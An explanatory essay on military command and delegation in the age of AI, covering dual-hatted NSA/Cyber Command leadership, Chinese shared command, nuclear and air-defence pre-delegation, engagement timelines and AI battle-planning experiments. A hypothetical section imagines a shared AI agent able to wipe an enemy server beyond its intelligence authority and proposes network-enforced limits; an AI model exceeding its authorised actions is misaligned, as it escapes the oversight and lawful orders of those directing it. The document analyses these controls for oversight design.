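With AI, the two bodies could also compete for computing resources. GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats* reports that Timothy Haugh, an earlier head of both, said they would look at sharing these resources. If another combatant command then needed the same machines for its own operation, the officer deciding who used them first might also lead one of the organizations competing for them.

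An officer who holds both commands can settle disputes between them quickly, but this can also blur accountability. When two leaders disagree and go to their superiors, each has to explain a position, and a superior has to choose. One officer can decide privately, and an investigator may later be unable to tell whether the officer weighed the lost intelligence or which post the final order came from.

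### One AI system under two authorities

Suppose the NSA and Cyber Command share an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps on a network by itself. This case and its safeguards are hypothetical. The agent has entered a server that an enemy missile brigade uses to order fuel and spare parts. An intelligence order lets the agent copy the brigade's messages. Cyber Command has drawn up a plan to wipe the server if war begins, but nobody has approved it.

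The agent has the same access and data whichever body it is working for, and it could wipe the server at any moment. Only an approved military order would make the deletion lawful. Instructing the agent to "collect only" is a weak safeguard because a model can misread an instruction. The network should withhold the ability to delete until a valid military order exists.

| What to record | While collecting | While attacking | What the network should enforce |
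|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The intelligence order and who issued it | The military order and who issued it | The agent can't start without a current order |
| Permitted action | Copy messages from the named server | Wipe the named server | Only the military order unlocks the delete function |
| Time limit | End of the collection period | End of the attack period | Access closes when the order expires |
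| Data | Who may see the messages and for what use | Which messages the attack team may use | The attack team receives only cleared data |
| Responsible person | NSA officer on duty | Cyber Command mission commander | Each approval carries that person's name and post |

Rudd would have to follow the same rule. If he said "go ahead" in a meeting about the server, NSA and Cyber Command staff could reasonably take that to mean different things. The record should show which post he was acting in and what he approved. Separate buildings or job titles would not be enough, because the NSA's revived hacking unit sometimes attacks targets as well as spying on them, according to Infobae.

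The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that using AI will always require a human to "double-, triple-check" compliance with the law (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*). An analyst can do this for an intelligence summary after the model has finished, but a deletion has to be checked before it happens.

Now suppose war begins at two in the morning and the defense secretary approves the attack while the agent is still copying messages. If the agent carried on with extra powers, nobody could be sure which of its later steps belonged to which operation. It should stop, save a record of what it has done, and close the intelligence session. The Cyber Command team would then start a new session with only the powers granted in the military order. Before the wipe, an officer should check that the server still belongs to the brigade, and the NSA should record what intelligence it will lose because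 of the attack.

A change in the other direction can be harder. If the secretary cancels the attack when the agent has deleted half the files, stopping immediately might leave the server working for the brigade and still reveal the intrusion. The order should therefore specify in advance whether the agent must stop, finish or try to restore the files. Any code the agent has left on enemy machines also needs its own expiry date, because the agent may no longer be able to reach it when the order is cancelled.

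These steps slow decisions, and speed is one of the main reasons for having a single leader. Staff can prepare the second session in advance and practise the change, which might cut the delay to minutes. Skipping the change would be faster still, but an intelligence tool could then be used as a weapon without a clear order.

### Shared command in China

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has almost the opposite arrangement. In larger units and on major warships, a commander and a political commissar, usually of equal rank, lead the unit together. Both sit on the unit's Communist Party committee, which decides important matters collectively. The commander is then responsible for carrying out military decisions, and the commissar for carrying out political ones. In an emergency, PLA rules allow the leaders to act first and report to the committee afterwards.

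The two officers answer to one Party hierarchy, headed by Xi Jinping as chairman of the Central Military Commission. They don't face Rudd's problem of separate legal authorities, but they must agree with each other. *Party on the Bridge* (Jeff Benson and Zi Yang, 2020) describes this shared responsibility aboard Chinese warships. Sharing responsibility could delay a captain whose software recommends firing within seconds, unless the committee has already agreed what he may do or he uses the emergency rule.

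The Party's wish for control could also make AI more attractive. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who studies the PLA, suggested in 2017 that the PLA might be drawn to rely on automation because it tends to keep decisions at high levels and has trouble finding skilled personnel. A senior leader who doesn't trust a young captain may prefer software that headquarters can configure.

Both effects could occur in the same force, with headquarters automating routine decisions while officers hesitate over unusual ones. The emergency rule may help little if officers fear the review that follows. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, and the military's newspaper accused him of undermining Xi's authority over the armed forces. The case is unlikely to encourage officers to act first and explain later.

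The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little direct evidence of how shared command would work in a fast engagement. A second leader could be useful when AI recommends an attack, because a commissar might question a target the commander was ready to accept. The commissar would need enough time to examine the target and enough technical training to recognise a bad recommendation.

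## How do commanders delegate decisions before a fight?

A Chinese captain can fire within seconds if his ship's Party committee has already agreed what he may shoot at. Other armed forces also pre-delegate decisions that arise too quickly, or too far from headquarters, for senior commanders to make.

Commanders can delegate only the authority they hold. If a brigade's orders forbid firing across a border, its commander can't authorize a battery to do so. The superior names the person or post that receives the authority, the event that activates it, and the targets, places or weapons that stay off limits. The subordinate reports each use. The superior also needs a way to end the delegation, such as a fixed expiry time, a cancelling order or the return of radio contact. A careful superior also decides whether the subordinate may delegate the authority further, which worried President Eisenhower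 in the case of nuclear weapons.

### Hold, tight and free

Much of a NATO air-defence crew's permission to fire comes from the weapon control status, which has three levels. Under "weapons hold" crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The commander responsible for a region's air defence normally sets the status, and can choose a different one for each kind of target, such as free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft.

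If an aircraft matches no flight plan and answers no radio call, a crew at weapons hold watches it. A crew at weapons tight keeps trying to identify it, because the crew must establish that the aircraft is hostile before firing. A crew at weapons free may shoot unless it has identified the aircraft as friendly.

Under weapons tight, units may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, so it does no harm if software labels an airliner "unknown". Under weapons free, they may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, and the same mistake could kill everyone aboard. A commander who wants to loosen the status therefore needs to know how often the software fails to recognise friendly and civilian aircraft. Test results on how well it recognises enemy aircraft won't help much.

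Controllers can also stop a single engagement. In American usage, "cease fire" means the crew must launch nothing more at the target but let missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that means the crew must stop firing and also destroy any missiles in flight if it can.

### Command by negation

The US Navy often delegates more broadly. The admiral in charge of a carrier group puts one officer in charge of air defence for the whole group and another in charge of hunting submarines. Both act on their own initiative and keep the admiral informed, and the admiral steps in only to forbid something. Sailors call this command by negation. It saves the admiral from having to approve dozens of routine decisions and lets the air-defence officer act without waiting for a reply.

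The drawback of command by negation is that officers can keep attacking when communications fail, because silence counts as consent. If they needed approval for every attack, they would have to stop. An admiral whose ships are under missile attack probably wants them to continue, but one who is trying to keep a crisis from turning into a war may not.

A human on the loop supervises a weapon in a similar way, but with less warning. The supervisor may see only a symbol and a countdown, whereas the admiral hears what a subordinate intends to do and can ask why.

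### Settings on Aegis and Patriot

On ships with the Aegis combat system, officers delegate some decisions in advance by entering rules into the software. Each rule, which the Navy calls a doctrine statement, pairs a description of a target with an action. One rule might cover any object not identified as friendly that is flying towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 1,000 kilometres an hour. (These figures are invented because the Navy keeps the real ones secret.) Depending on the settings, Aegis alerts the crew, prepares an engagement for an officer to approve, or fires by itself in a mode called Auto-Special. A captain can use one set of rules in the open ocean and a stricter set in a strait with many airliners overhead. The crew can block launches with a fire-inhibit switch.

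In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software tracks and ranks targets, but a crew member must order each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches at targets that meet its criteria unless the crew intervenes. Crews have used automatic mode mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond and usually look quite different from aircraft on radar. Even so, in 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied jets that the system had classified as missiles.

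A Patriot battery's headquarters can approve each engagement itself or let the battery engage under standing rules. If the battery loses contact with everyone above it, its commander decides whether to engage, within the rules already in force.

The control status is an order to people and doesn't change the mode set on the machine, so the two can conflict. If headquarters radios "weapons hold" and the console stays in automatic, the launcher may fire even though the crew has been ordered not to. To prevent this, someone has to know that the setting needs changing and change it.

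An officer can read an Aegis doctrine statement and object to a number in it. That is much harder with a neural network that has learned to recognise attack drones from thousands of pictures, and the commander who authorises it relies on examples that somebody else chose.

### An air-defence order, field by field

In the invented order below, the regional air-defence commander lets a battery fire automatically for one night. The battery uses AI-guided interceptors to protect a port against one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode.

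| Field | Order | What software can enforce | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Intercept within 12 km of the harbour, never over the town | Block shots with a predicted intercept point outside the area | Where debris will fall and who is there tonight |
| Start and end | 22:00 to 04:00 | Leave automatic mode at 04:00 | Whether the threat has ended sooner |
| Target type | Attack drones approaching the port below 1,000 m at 120–250 km/h | Check height, speed and course, and compare the image with known drones | Whether the object really is an attack drone |
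| Excluded objects | Crewed aircraft, friendly drones, anything in the medical-flight corridor | Block shots into the corridor or at objects sending a valid friendly signal | Whether an object without a signal is a friend with a broken transmitter |
| Number of shots | Two per target, twelve in all | Count launches and lock the launcher | Whether twelve suits the raid that comes |
| Who can cancel | The regional commander, the battery commander or the console officer, each acting alone | Accept a stop command from any of them | When to cancel |
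| Lost communications | Continue for ten minutes, then fire only with the console officer's approval | Start a timer and change the mode | Whether the silence means jamming, a fault or an attack on headquarters |
| Reporting | Report each engagement within five minutes | Send the time, place and sensor data | Whether the target was hostile |

Software can enforce the order's time limit and shot limit almost completely. For the target type, it can enforce only measurements, such as speed and height, that stand in for what the commander cares about. Suppose that at 01:30 a rescue helicopter with a failed transmitter leaves the medical corridor to avoid a storm. It flies towards the port at 200 kilometres an hour and a height of 300 metres, which is within every numerical limit in the order. The only automatic safeguard left is the image comparison, which has to work at night and in rain. The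 console officer might save the helicopter, because she has heard about the flight and can press stop without anyone's permission.

If an order allows twelve shots and the system fires two interceptors at each target, it can engage six drones. If eight arrive, two get through unless someone authorizes more shots. But with a higher limit, a faulty classifier could cause more mistaken shots before anyone investigated. The commander has to set the limit before knowing which problem will occur.

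The ten-minute rule is a similar bet. Automatic firing continues for ten minutes after the link drops, so that an enemy cannot stop it at once by jamming one radio. It then ends, because a battery that headquarters could not reach might otherwise keep firing until four in the morning.

In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote (2024), a retired American air force general, proposes a division of labour that fits this order fairly well. People would decide to use lethal force and set its limits by geography, mission, time and target. Machines would identify the targets and match weapons to them. People could veto the result and would decide whether to stop before the time limit. Hinote calls these divisions hypotheses and expects some to prove wrong.

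### Can a machine stand in for a junior officer?

Commanders have long delegated to people they could not reach. Under mission command, a superior explains the purpose of an operation and lets the subordinate work out how to carry it out. NATO describes this as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, when distance and speed had made it impossible for one general to direct a whole battle. The American strategist John Boyd compared it to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's purpose in return for wide freedom.

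A machine's permissions only weakly resemble a contract of this kind. A lieutenant ordered to protect the port knows that shooting down a rescue helicopter does nothing to protect it, even if nobody wrote that down. She can refuse an unlawful order, and she knows that she may face a court martial. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that no court can punish a robot.

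James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) takes the objection further. (OODA, for observe, orient, decide and act, is Boyd's version of the decision loop.) Johnson argues that the spread of AI makes human commanders more important, because safe command depends on the commander's intentions, the law and ethical leadership, which machines cannot supply. His case is mostly theoretical and predates the recent advances in language models. A current model can often restate a commander's purpose and apply it to a case the order didn't cover. That weakens the claim about understanding, but it doesn't come close to showing that a model would do this reliably under fire, and it doesn't affect the points about refusal and punishment.

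The fixed rules in Aegis are closer to the opposite of mission command, because an officer who sets speed limits and shot counts for a machine is giving very detailed orders. Western writers contrast mission command with the "detailed command" they associate with Russia, in which the superior prescribes the means as well as the end. Subordinates carry out the orders under detailed command too, so decentralised execution alone doesn't amount to mission command.

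Defenders of these weapons can reply that the comparison is misplaced. Nobody expects a torpedo to understand its captain's intent or to stand trial. The captain chooses where and when to fire it, accepts that it will home in on what it detects, and answers for the result. On this view, the commander authorises the use of a weapon rather than delegating to it, and setting the machine's permissions is part of aiming it.

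That reply seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle how much a commander can safely leave to the machine. A torpedo runs for minutes through water the captain has just studied, whereas the battery at the port may have to tell attack drones from other aircraft for six hours while the regional commander is asleep. With a human crew, he would have relied on the lieutenant's judgment in cases his order didn't cover. If the machine is only a weapon, he has to build that judgment into the order beforehand or station someone who has it at the console. A machine's permissions should therefore usually be narrower than a lieutenant's for the same task.

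Lieutenants are also imperfect delegates, since they misread orders, panic and sometimes disobey. One advantage of software is that it will stop at a set time, such as 04:00, if its clock is right.

Hinote wants to combine the two kinds of delegation. A commander and staff would train what he calls command algorithms in thousands of simulations, then send copies to subordinate headquarters when the war begins. Subordinates who lost contact with the commander would still have a far more detailed guide to the commander's intent than the usual five-paragraph order.

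Hinote also warns that engineers cannot reproduce a real war on a test range, so the algorithms would meet some conditions for the first time in combat. They might be fooled by enemy decoys or use up scarce missiles too quickly. Somebody on the spot would have to notice such errors and correct the software during the fighting, and Hinote writes that this takes a deep appreciation of the commander's intent. Like mission command, his scheme therefore needs a well-prepared subordinate, who must also judge the software.

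### Nuclear weapons under Eisenhower

American presidents have delegated a far more dangerous decision in advance, the use of nuclear weapons. *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, a 1956 policy that appears in The President and the Bomb, left any such advance permission to the president. That April, Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. In May 1957 he authorised wider instructions, which his officials then spent more than two years drafting.

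Eisenhower had a strong reason to delegate. A Soviet attack might kill the president or cut his communications, and Moscow might be more tempted to attack if nobody else could order a response. Burr (2001), who edits declassified records for the National Security Archive, a private research institute, adds that Eisenhower did not expect Soviet leaders to choose their own destruction. That belief helped him tolerate the risks of delegating.

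The heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command were among those who received the authority. According to Burr, the instructions described several major attacks that could justify a nuclear response, including a submarine's missile launch against the United States and a major assault, nuclear or not, on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a lawful successor.

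A September 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, shows how the limits varied with the target. According to the National Security Archive, senior commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. After a Soviet attack on the United States or its forces abroad, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as the survival of the command allowed. If the Soviets had attacked only forces abroad, a commander who couldn't reach the president could strike the attackers but wasn't automatically allowed to strike the Soviet Union.

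*"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, a February 1957 document from The President and the Bomb, also allowed commanders to use only the size and number of weapons they needed against necessary military targets, and required them to report immediately to the president.

Eisenhower went over the wording himself. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked Deputy Defense Secretary Thomas Gates to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

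Even so, the authority may have spread in the way Eisenhower had tried to prevent. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a Pentagon consultant, wrote in his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine* that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had delegated his authority to the next level down. Felt did this for the same reason as Eisenhower, because those subordinates regularly lost contact with Hawaii. Ellsberg's account is partly a recollection from decades later. When the first documents came out in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that it was still unclear how widely commanders had received the authority.

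Lost communications caused another difficulty, because a complete radio failure could count as evidence of war. The Joint Chiefs' instructions to the Atlantic commander, which survive in heavily censored form in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required him to try every available means of contact. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible. According to Ellsberg, Hawaii and Washington were out of touch for part of every day. If the Pacific commander had similar instructions, as seems likely, whether he assumed an attack depended heavily on how hard his staff tried the other lines.

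Other nuclear states face the same choice. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that they all give their forces the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, whether or not they also delegate the authority, and that they differ mainly in when. A submarine crew that can launch without a code from headquarters has that ability from the day it sails. Fiona Cunningham, a US-based scholar of China's forces, wrote in 2025 that pre-delegation to Chinese submarines "cannot be ruled out".

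### How a delegation goes wrong

A delegation can outlast the situation that justified it. By 1964 the American instructions delegating authority to use nuclear weapons had the code name Furtherance, and President Johnson approved an updated version that he understood to be basically Eisenhower's. During the 1960s the Soviet Union acquired enough nuclear weapons to do enormous damage in response to a full American attack. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of those years, had been urging more flexible nuclear plans, but Johnson did not approve a change to the orders for a full response until October 1968.

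Secrecy probably helped the instructions survive. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that even people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear communications could not discuss them, so few of the experts who might have found the fault could look for it. At the port, a commander could make the same mistake by renewing the one-night order every evening for a month, even though the town reopens its airfield during that time. The expiry time only helps if the person renewing the order rereads it first.

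A delegation can also be broader than its author realised. At a White House meeting on 14 October 1968, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told Johnson that the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, according to notes from the National Security Archive. Burr explains that this applied whichever country had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, called the arrangement dangerous, and the Joint Chiefs agreed. Johnson approved new orders the next day, but they took effect only after a briefing for the commanders on 4 November. Under the new orders, commanders could make a limited response against the country that had attacked, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

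Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with Bundy's careful summary from four years earlier. This may be because the permission was narrower than the war plan behind it. The first American nuclear war plans called for massive strikes from the start, so a commander with permission to "respond" may have had few options other than a massive strike. Burr leaves open which plan Clifford meant.

A software update can make the order for the port cover more targets, even if its wording stays the same, if the new version also classifies some hobby drones as attack drones. The regional commander would have to compare the two versions' test results to find out.

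Sometimes nobody can withdraw a delegation once it takes effect. The Atlantic instructions required the commander to warn his crewed retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. He could recall a bomber by radio, but not a ballistic missile. An attack drone beyond radio range can't be recalled either, and will stop or turn back only if its makers have built in a time limit or an order to return. This is one reason engineers now propose that the weapon itself enforce the expiry of delegated authority.

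Withdrawal can also fail when the person with the right to cancel doesn't know what is in force. For example, a battery commander who takes over at midnight inherits every permission the previous commander left on. Johnson's staff seem to have handled this properly. They apparently passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger before Richard Nixon took office, though historians still don't know whether Nixon changed the orders.

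## How much time does a fast engagement leave for a human decision?

Before an attack, commanders delegate the decision to fire partly because they expect to have too little time to make it once the attack begins. The time available depends on how far away the defender can detect the attack, how fast the weapon flies and how long the defender's equipment takes to respond. For a ship facing a single missile, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

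### One ship, one missile

An anti-ship missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first detect it is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The constant depends on the Earth's radius, which RF Essentials, an engineering website, multiplies by 4/3 because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards. With an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 27.6 km.

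Suppose the ship has to destroy the missile when it is 10 km away. The ship's radar and software need 8 seconds to form a track, which is a record of the missile's position and course steady enough to aim with. The interceptor averages 900 metres a second, so it needs another 11 seconds to fly 10 km. These steps take 19 seconds whether a person or a machine decides to fire. The crew's time to decide is the time the missile takes to fly from the horizon to the 10 km line, minus those 19 seconds. These figures are illustrative and describe no particular ship or missile.

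| Missile speed | Intercept distance | Missile's flight from horizon to intercept | Forming a track | Interceptor's flight | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 m/s | 10 km | 61 s | 8 s | 11 s | About 42 s |
| 850 m/s | 10 km | 21 s | 8 s | 11 s | Under 2 s |
| 850 m/s | 5 km | 27 s | 8 s | 6 s | About 13 s |

The faster missile flies about three times as fast as the slower one but leaves only about 1/25 of the decision time, because tracking and interceptor flight still take 19 seconds. Letting the faster missile come within 5 km of the ship gives the crew another 11 seconds. It would then be 6 seconds away, so a miss would leave almost no time for a second shot.

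The calculation assumes that the radar detects the missile the moment it clears the horizon, the interceptor launches at once and the first shot works. In practice, reflections from the waves can delay detection, and a launcher needs time to prepare. Either delay could use up the 2 seconds. The crew could also have more time than calculated. Layers of air near the sea can carry radar waves past the usual horizon, as RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* notes, and another ship or aircraft may give earlier warning.

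In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea, and the ship had to use its last-resort gun. A missile travelling at 290 metres a second would cover that distance in about six seconds. It was unclear why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile, but Jan van Tol, a retired navy captain, suggested in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* that it might have flown too low for the crew to see it earlier.

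Ballistic missiles come down from high altitude, so the horizon matters less, but they are much faster. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney, which fought off Houthi attacks for months, said his crew had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time they had to work out whether the missile was heading their way and within reach, and make sure nobody was out on deck. Robertson was giving reporters an estimate, not a logged time. He also said the crew used pre-planned responses and relied heavily on the officers running the watch (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*). Much of the human decision in those seconds was probably to recognise a situation the crew had already rehearsed.

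### Many targets, one operator

Suppose 20 attack drones arrive within 60 seconds and an operator needs 10 seconds to decide on each. She can decide on six. For the other 14, either the software decides or nobody does. To decide on all 20 herself, she would have to spend three seconds on each.

Twenty decisions of 10 seconds each make 200 seconds of work, so four operators could in theory handle them in a minute, but only if they divided the drones perfectly and hardly paused. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. At 70 per cent, one operator makes four decisions a minute, so the raid needs five operators. A crew might work above that level for a minute, but probably not throughout a long raid.

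The rate at which threats arrive matters more than their total number. On 19 October 2023 the Carney faced 19 threats, almost as many as in this example, but the fight went on for hours. If the threats had been spread evenly over just two hours, the crew would have had more than six minutes for each. An attacker who wants to overload the defenders will therefore try to make all the threats arrive at once.

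### How many drones can one person supervise?

Operators also have to look after their own drones, and researchers have a formula for how many one person can handle. They call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as one measure of how much attention robots demand, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure it. In its usual form it is

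fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance. If a drone can fly unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to five others before the first one needs her again. She can therefore handle six drones in total, a number called the fan-out.

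The formula assumes that the drones need help one at a time and that the operator always notices immediately. In practice, two drones may need her at the same moment, so one has to wait, or she may not realise that a drone is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time a drone waits in either case to the interaction time before dividing. If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds on average, the fan-out drops from six to three (50 ÷ 25 + 1).

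To see how much waiting matters, they had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air-defence targets. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text. The most automated armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. In the busier sessions, counting the waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent for the most automated version and by up to 67 per cent for the others.

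Operators not noticing that a drone needed them accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Operators struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But a navy or air force that shortens each interaction without helping operators notice when a drone needs them may gain less than the original formula predicts.

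A newer study supports this. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time conflates how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. They tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The more an operator misjudged a robot's ability, the fewer robots they could handle. Operators waste time checking drones they trust too little and leave drones they trust too much in trouble.

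Fan-out is also an average, so an operator who can manage six drones over an hour may still be overwhelmed if all six find a possible target in the same ten seconds. It is even less useful for defence, because operators cannot postpone dealing with an incoming missile.

### The DASH experiments

Staff planning an air operation work in minutes rather than seconds, and the US Air Force has measured how much time AI can save them. In 2025 it ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas, named DASH, in which software developers built tools alongside the military crews who would use them. After the first, in April, the officer in charge said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The Air Force later gave figures for the second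 and third experiments.

In the second experiment, that summer, crews had to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team first watched crews do this without software, then built and adjusted their tools. At the end, crews using the software competed against crews working without it. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

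Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part, was more cautious. He said the machine produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He thought people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

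That checking also takes time. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. If an officer spent ten seconds on each solution, one problem would take 50 minutes, compared with the 16 minutes a crew needed without software. A tool's ranking of its suggestions therefore matters as much as its speed, because people need to be able to safely ignore most of them.

In the third experiment, in September, people and machines planned whole courses of action, such as how to get a bomber to its target with the tankers and jammers it needs. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes, and evaluators considered 48 per cent of their plans viable and tactically valid. The machines took under a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best tool with the human plans as a group,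 so the gap between a typical tool and a good crew may be much smaller.

The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages to read beforehand. People often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure, whereas the company with the best tool had put all of it into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

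So at least in the exercise, some of the fast plans were usable, while many of the slow human ones weren't. The experiment doesn't show how the same tools would do with messy, unprepared data, or how they would compare with an experienced staff working on a familiar problem. The organisers also had to insert the effects of weather by hand, and weather had spoiled the infrared plan a few months earlier.

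In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of these functions in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool identified what a crew could do about a target, a second matched weapons to it, and a third built the plan. Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysts were still working on the data. Henley said in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later DASH experiment changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working. That is a much better test of whether fast plans stay lawful, but the article gives no figures for speed or viability.

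Staff who save time by having AI write a plan can also lose that time later if the plan is flawed. In July 2025, a team in a wargame at the US Army War College asked an AI tool based on GPT-4o for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. One of them still deferred to the machine, an instance of automation bias. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), who report the game in *AI Command and Staff*, say the team nearly lost the match because of the mistake. They call their evidence anecdotal, and the model was more than a year old at the time, but staff using a faster model would still need to check what its plan had left out.

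### Who sets the deadline?

The enemy sets the deadline when a missile is on its way. If the Carney's crew had taken a minute to think about a ballistic missile, the missile would have landed. An air force planning to bomb a bridge usually sets its own deadline, and it can spend another hour checking because the bridge will still be there. In a headquarters, the bombing decision can still feel as urgent as the missile defense.

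In the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces attacked 2,000 targets in four days, and commanders chose much of that speed. They could have attacked fixed targets such as buildings over eight days instead, but Iran would have had longer to move equipment and fire back. A commander may reasonably decide that this risk is too high, and can be asked to justify that decision.

Many cases fall in between. Suppose a drone finds a mobile missile launcher that will probably drive away in ten minutes. The enemy has set that deadline, but an attacker who misses it may lose only an opportunity. If the launcher is raising its missile to fire at a city, thousands of people could die if the attack comes too late. A commander deciding how much human checking to give up should therefore ask what happens if nobody decides in time, because the risk of losing a target justifies much less haste than the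 risk of losing a ship.

Military organisations often fail to distinguish chosen speed from imposed speed. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, opens an account of MASH by stating that American forces must decide faster than any adversary. Competition can bring chosen speed closer to imposed speed, because if an enemy can replan its operations in one minute, a staff that takes 19 will keep producing plans for a situation that no longer exists. That doesn't mean every strike has to be fast. A staff can use software to keep its picture of the battle up to date and still take an hour to decide whether to hit a particular building.

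Sochia's description suggests that saved time tends to go to more taskings. His team did five or six in the time it had taken to do one, so people had about ten minutes for each instead of nearly an hour. This is unsurprising in an experiment designed to increase output, but a commander in a real campaign who wanted the saved time spent on checking would have to set it aside for that.

### Does speed force militaries to let machines decide?

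Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now move too fast for unaided human thought, and that the advantage will go to whoever can act coherently at the speed of computers. She therefore wants command systems to let people exercise authority "at machine speed" instead of keeping forms of human involvement that suited slower wars. People would still approve decisions that risk escalation, supervise where speed matters more, and shape the software's goals and thresholds throughout.

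Annett offers no measurements, but the missile calculation supports her argument in at least one case. Nobody can complete the Carney crew's checks in under 2 seconds. A captain who insists on approving each launch against an 850-metre-a-second missile first seen at the horizon is in effect relying on luck, decoys or the ship's close-range gun.

Critics can reply that the 2 seconds depend on the ship's equipment as well as the missile. The horizon limits the range of a radar on a mast, and a higher radar can detect targets much further away. CSIS's *Extending the Horizon* calculates that a sensor 10 feet off the ground can detect a target flying at 300 feet from about 25 nautical miles away. The range increases to 144 nautical miles for a sensor on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet, and to about 323 for one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet. For the ship in the example, a sensor at 3,000 metres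 would extend the horizon from 27.6 km to about 235 km, giving the crew roughly four minutes instead of 2 seconds to decide about the faster missile.

Four minutes is enough to question a track and call another ship. The crew gets that long only if the enemy launched from far enough away, the sensor can pick out the missile against the sea, and the link to the ship works. A balloon is easy to find and hard to defend. If the enemy shoots it down, the crew is back to 2 seconds, so the captain needs a second set of orders for that case.

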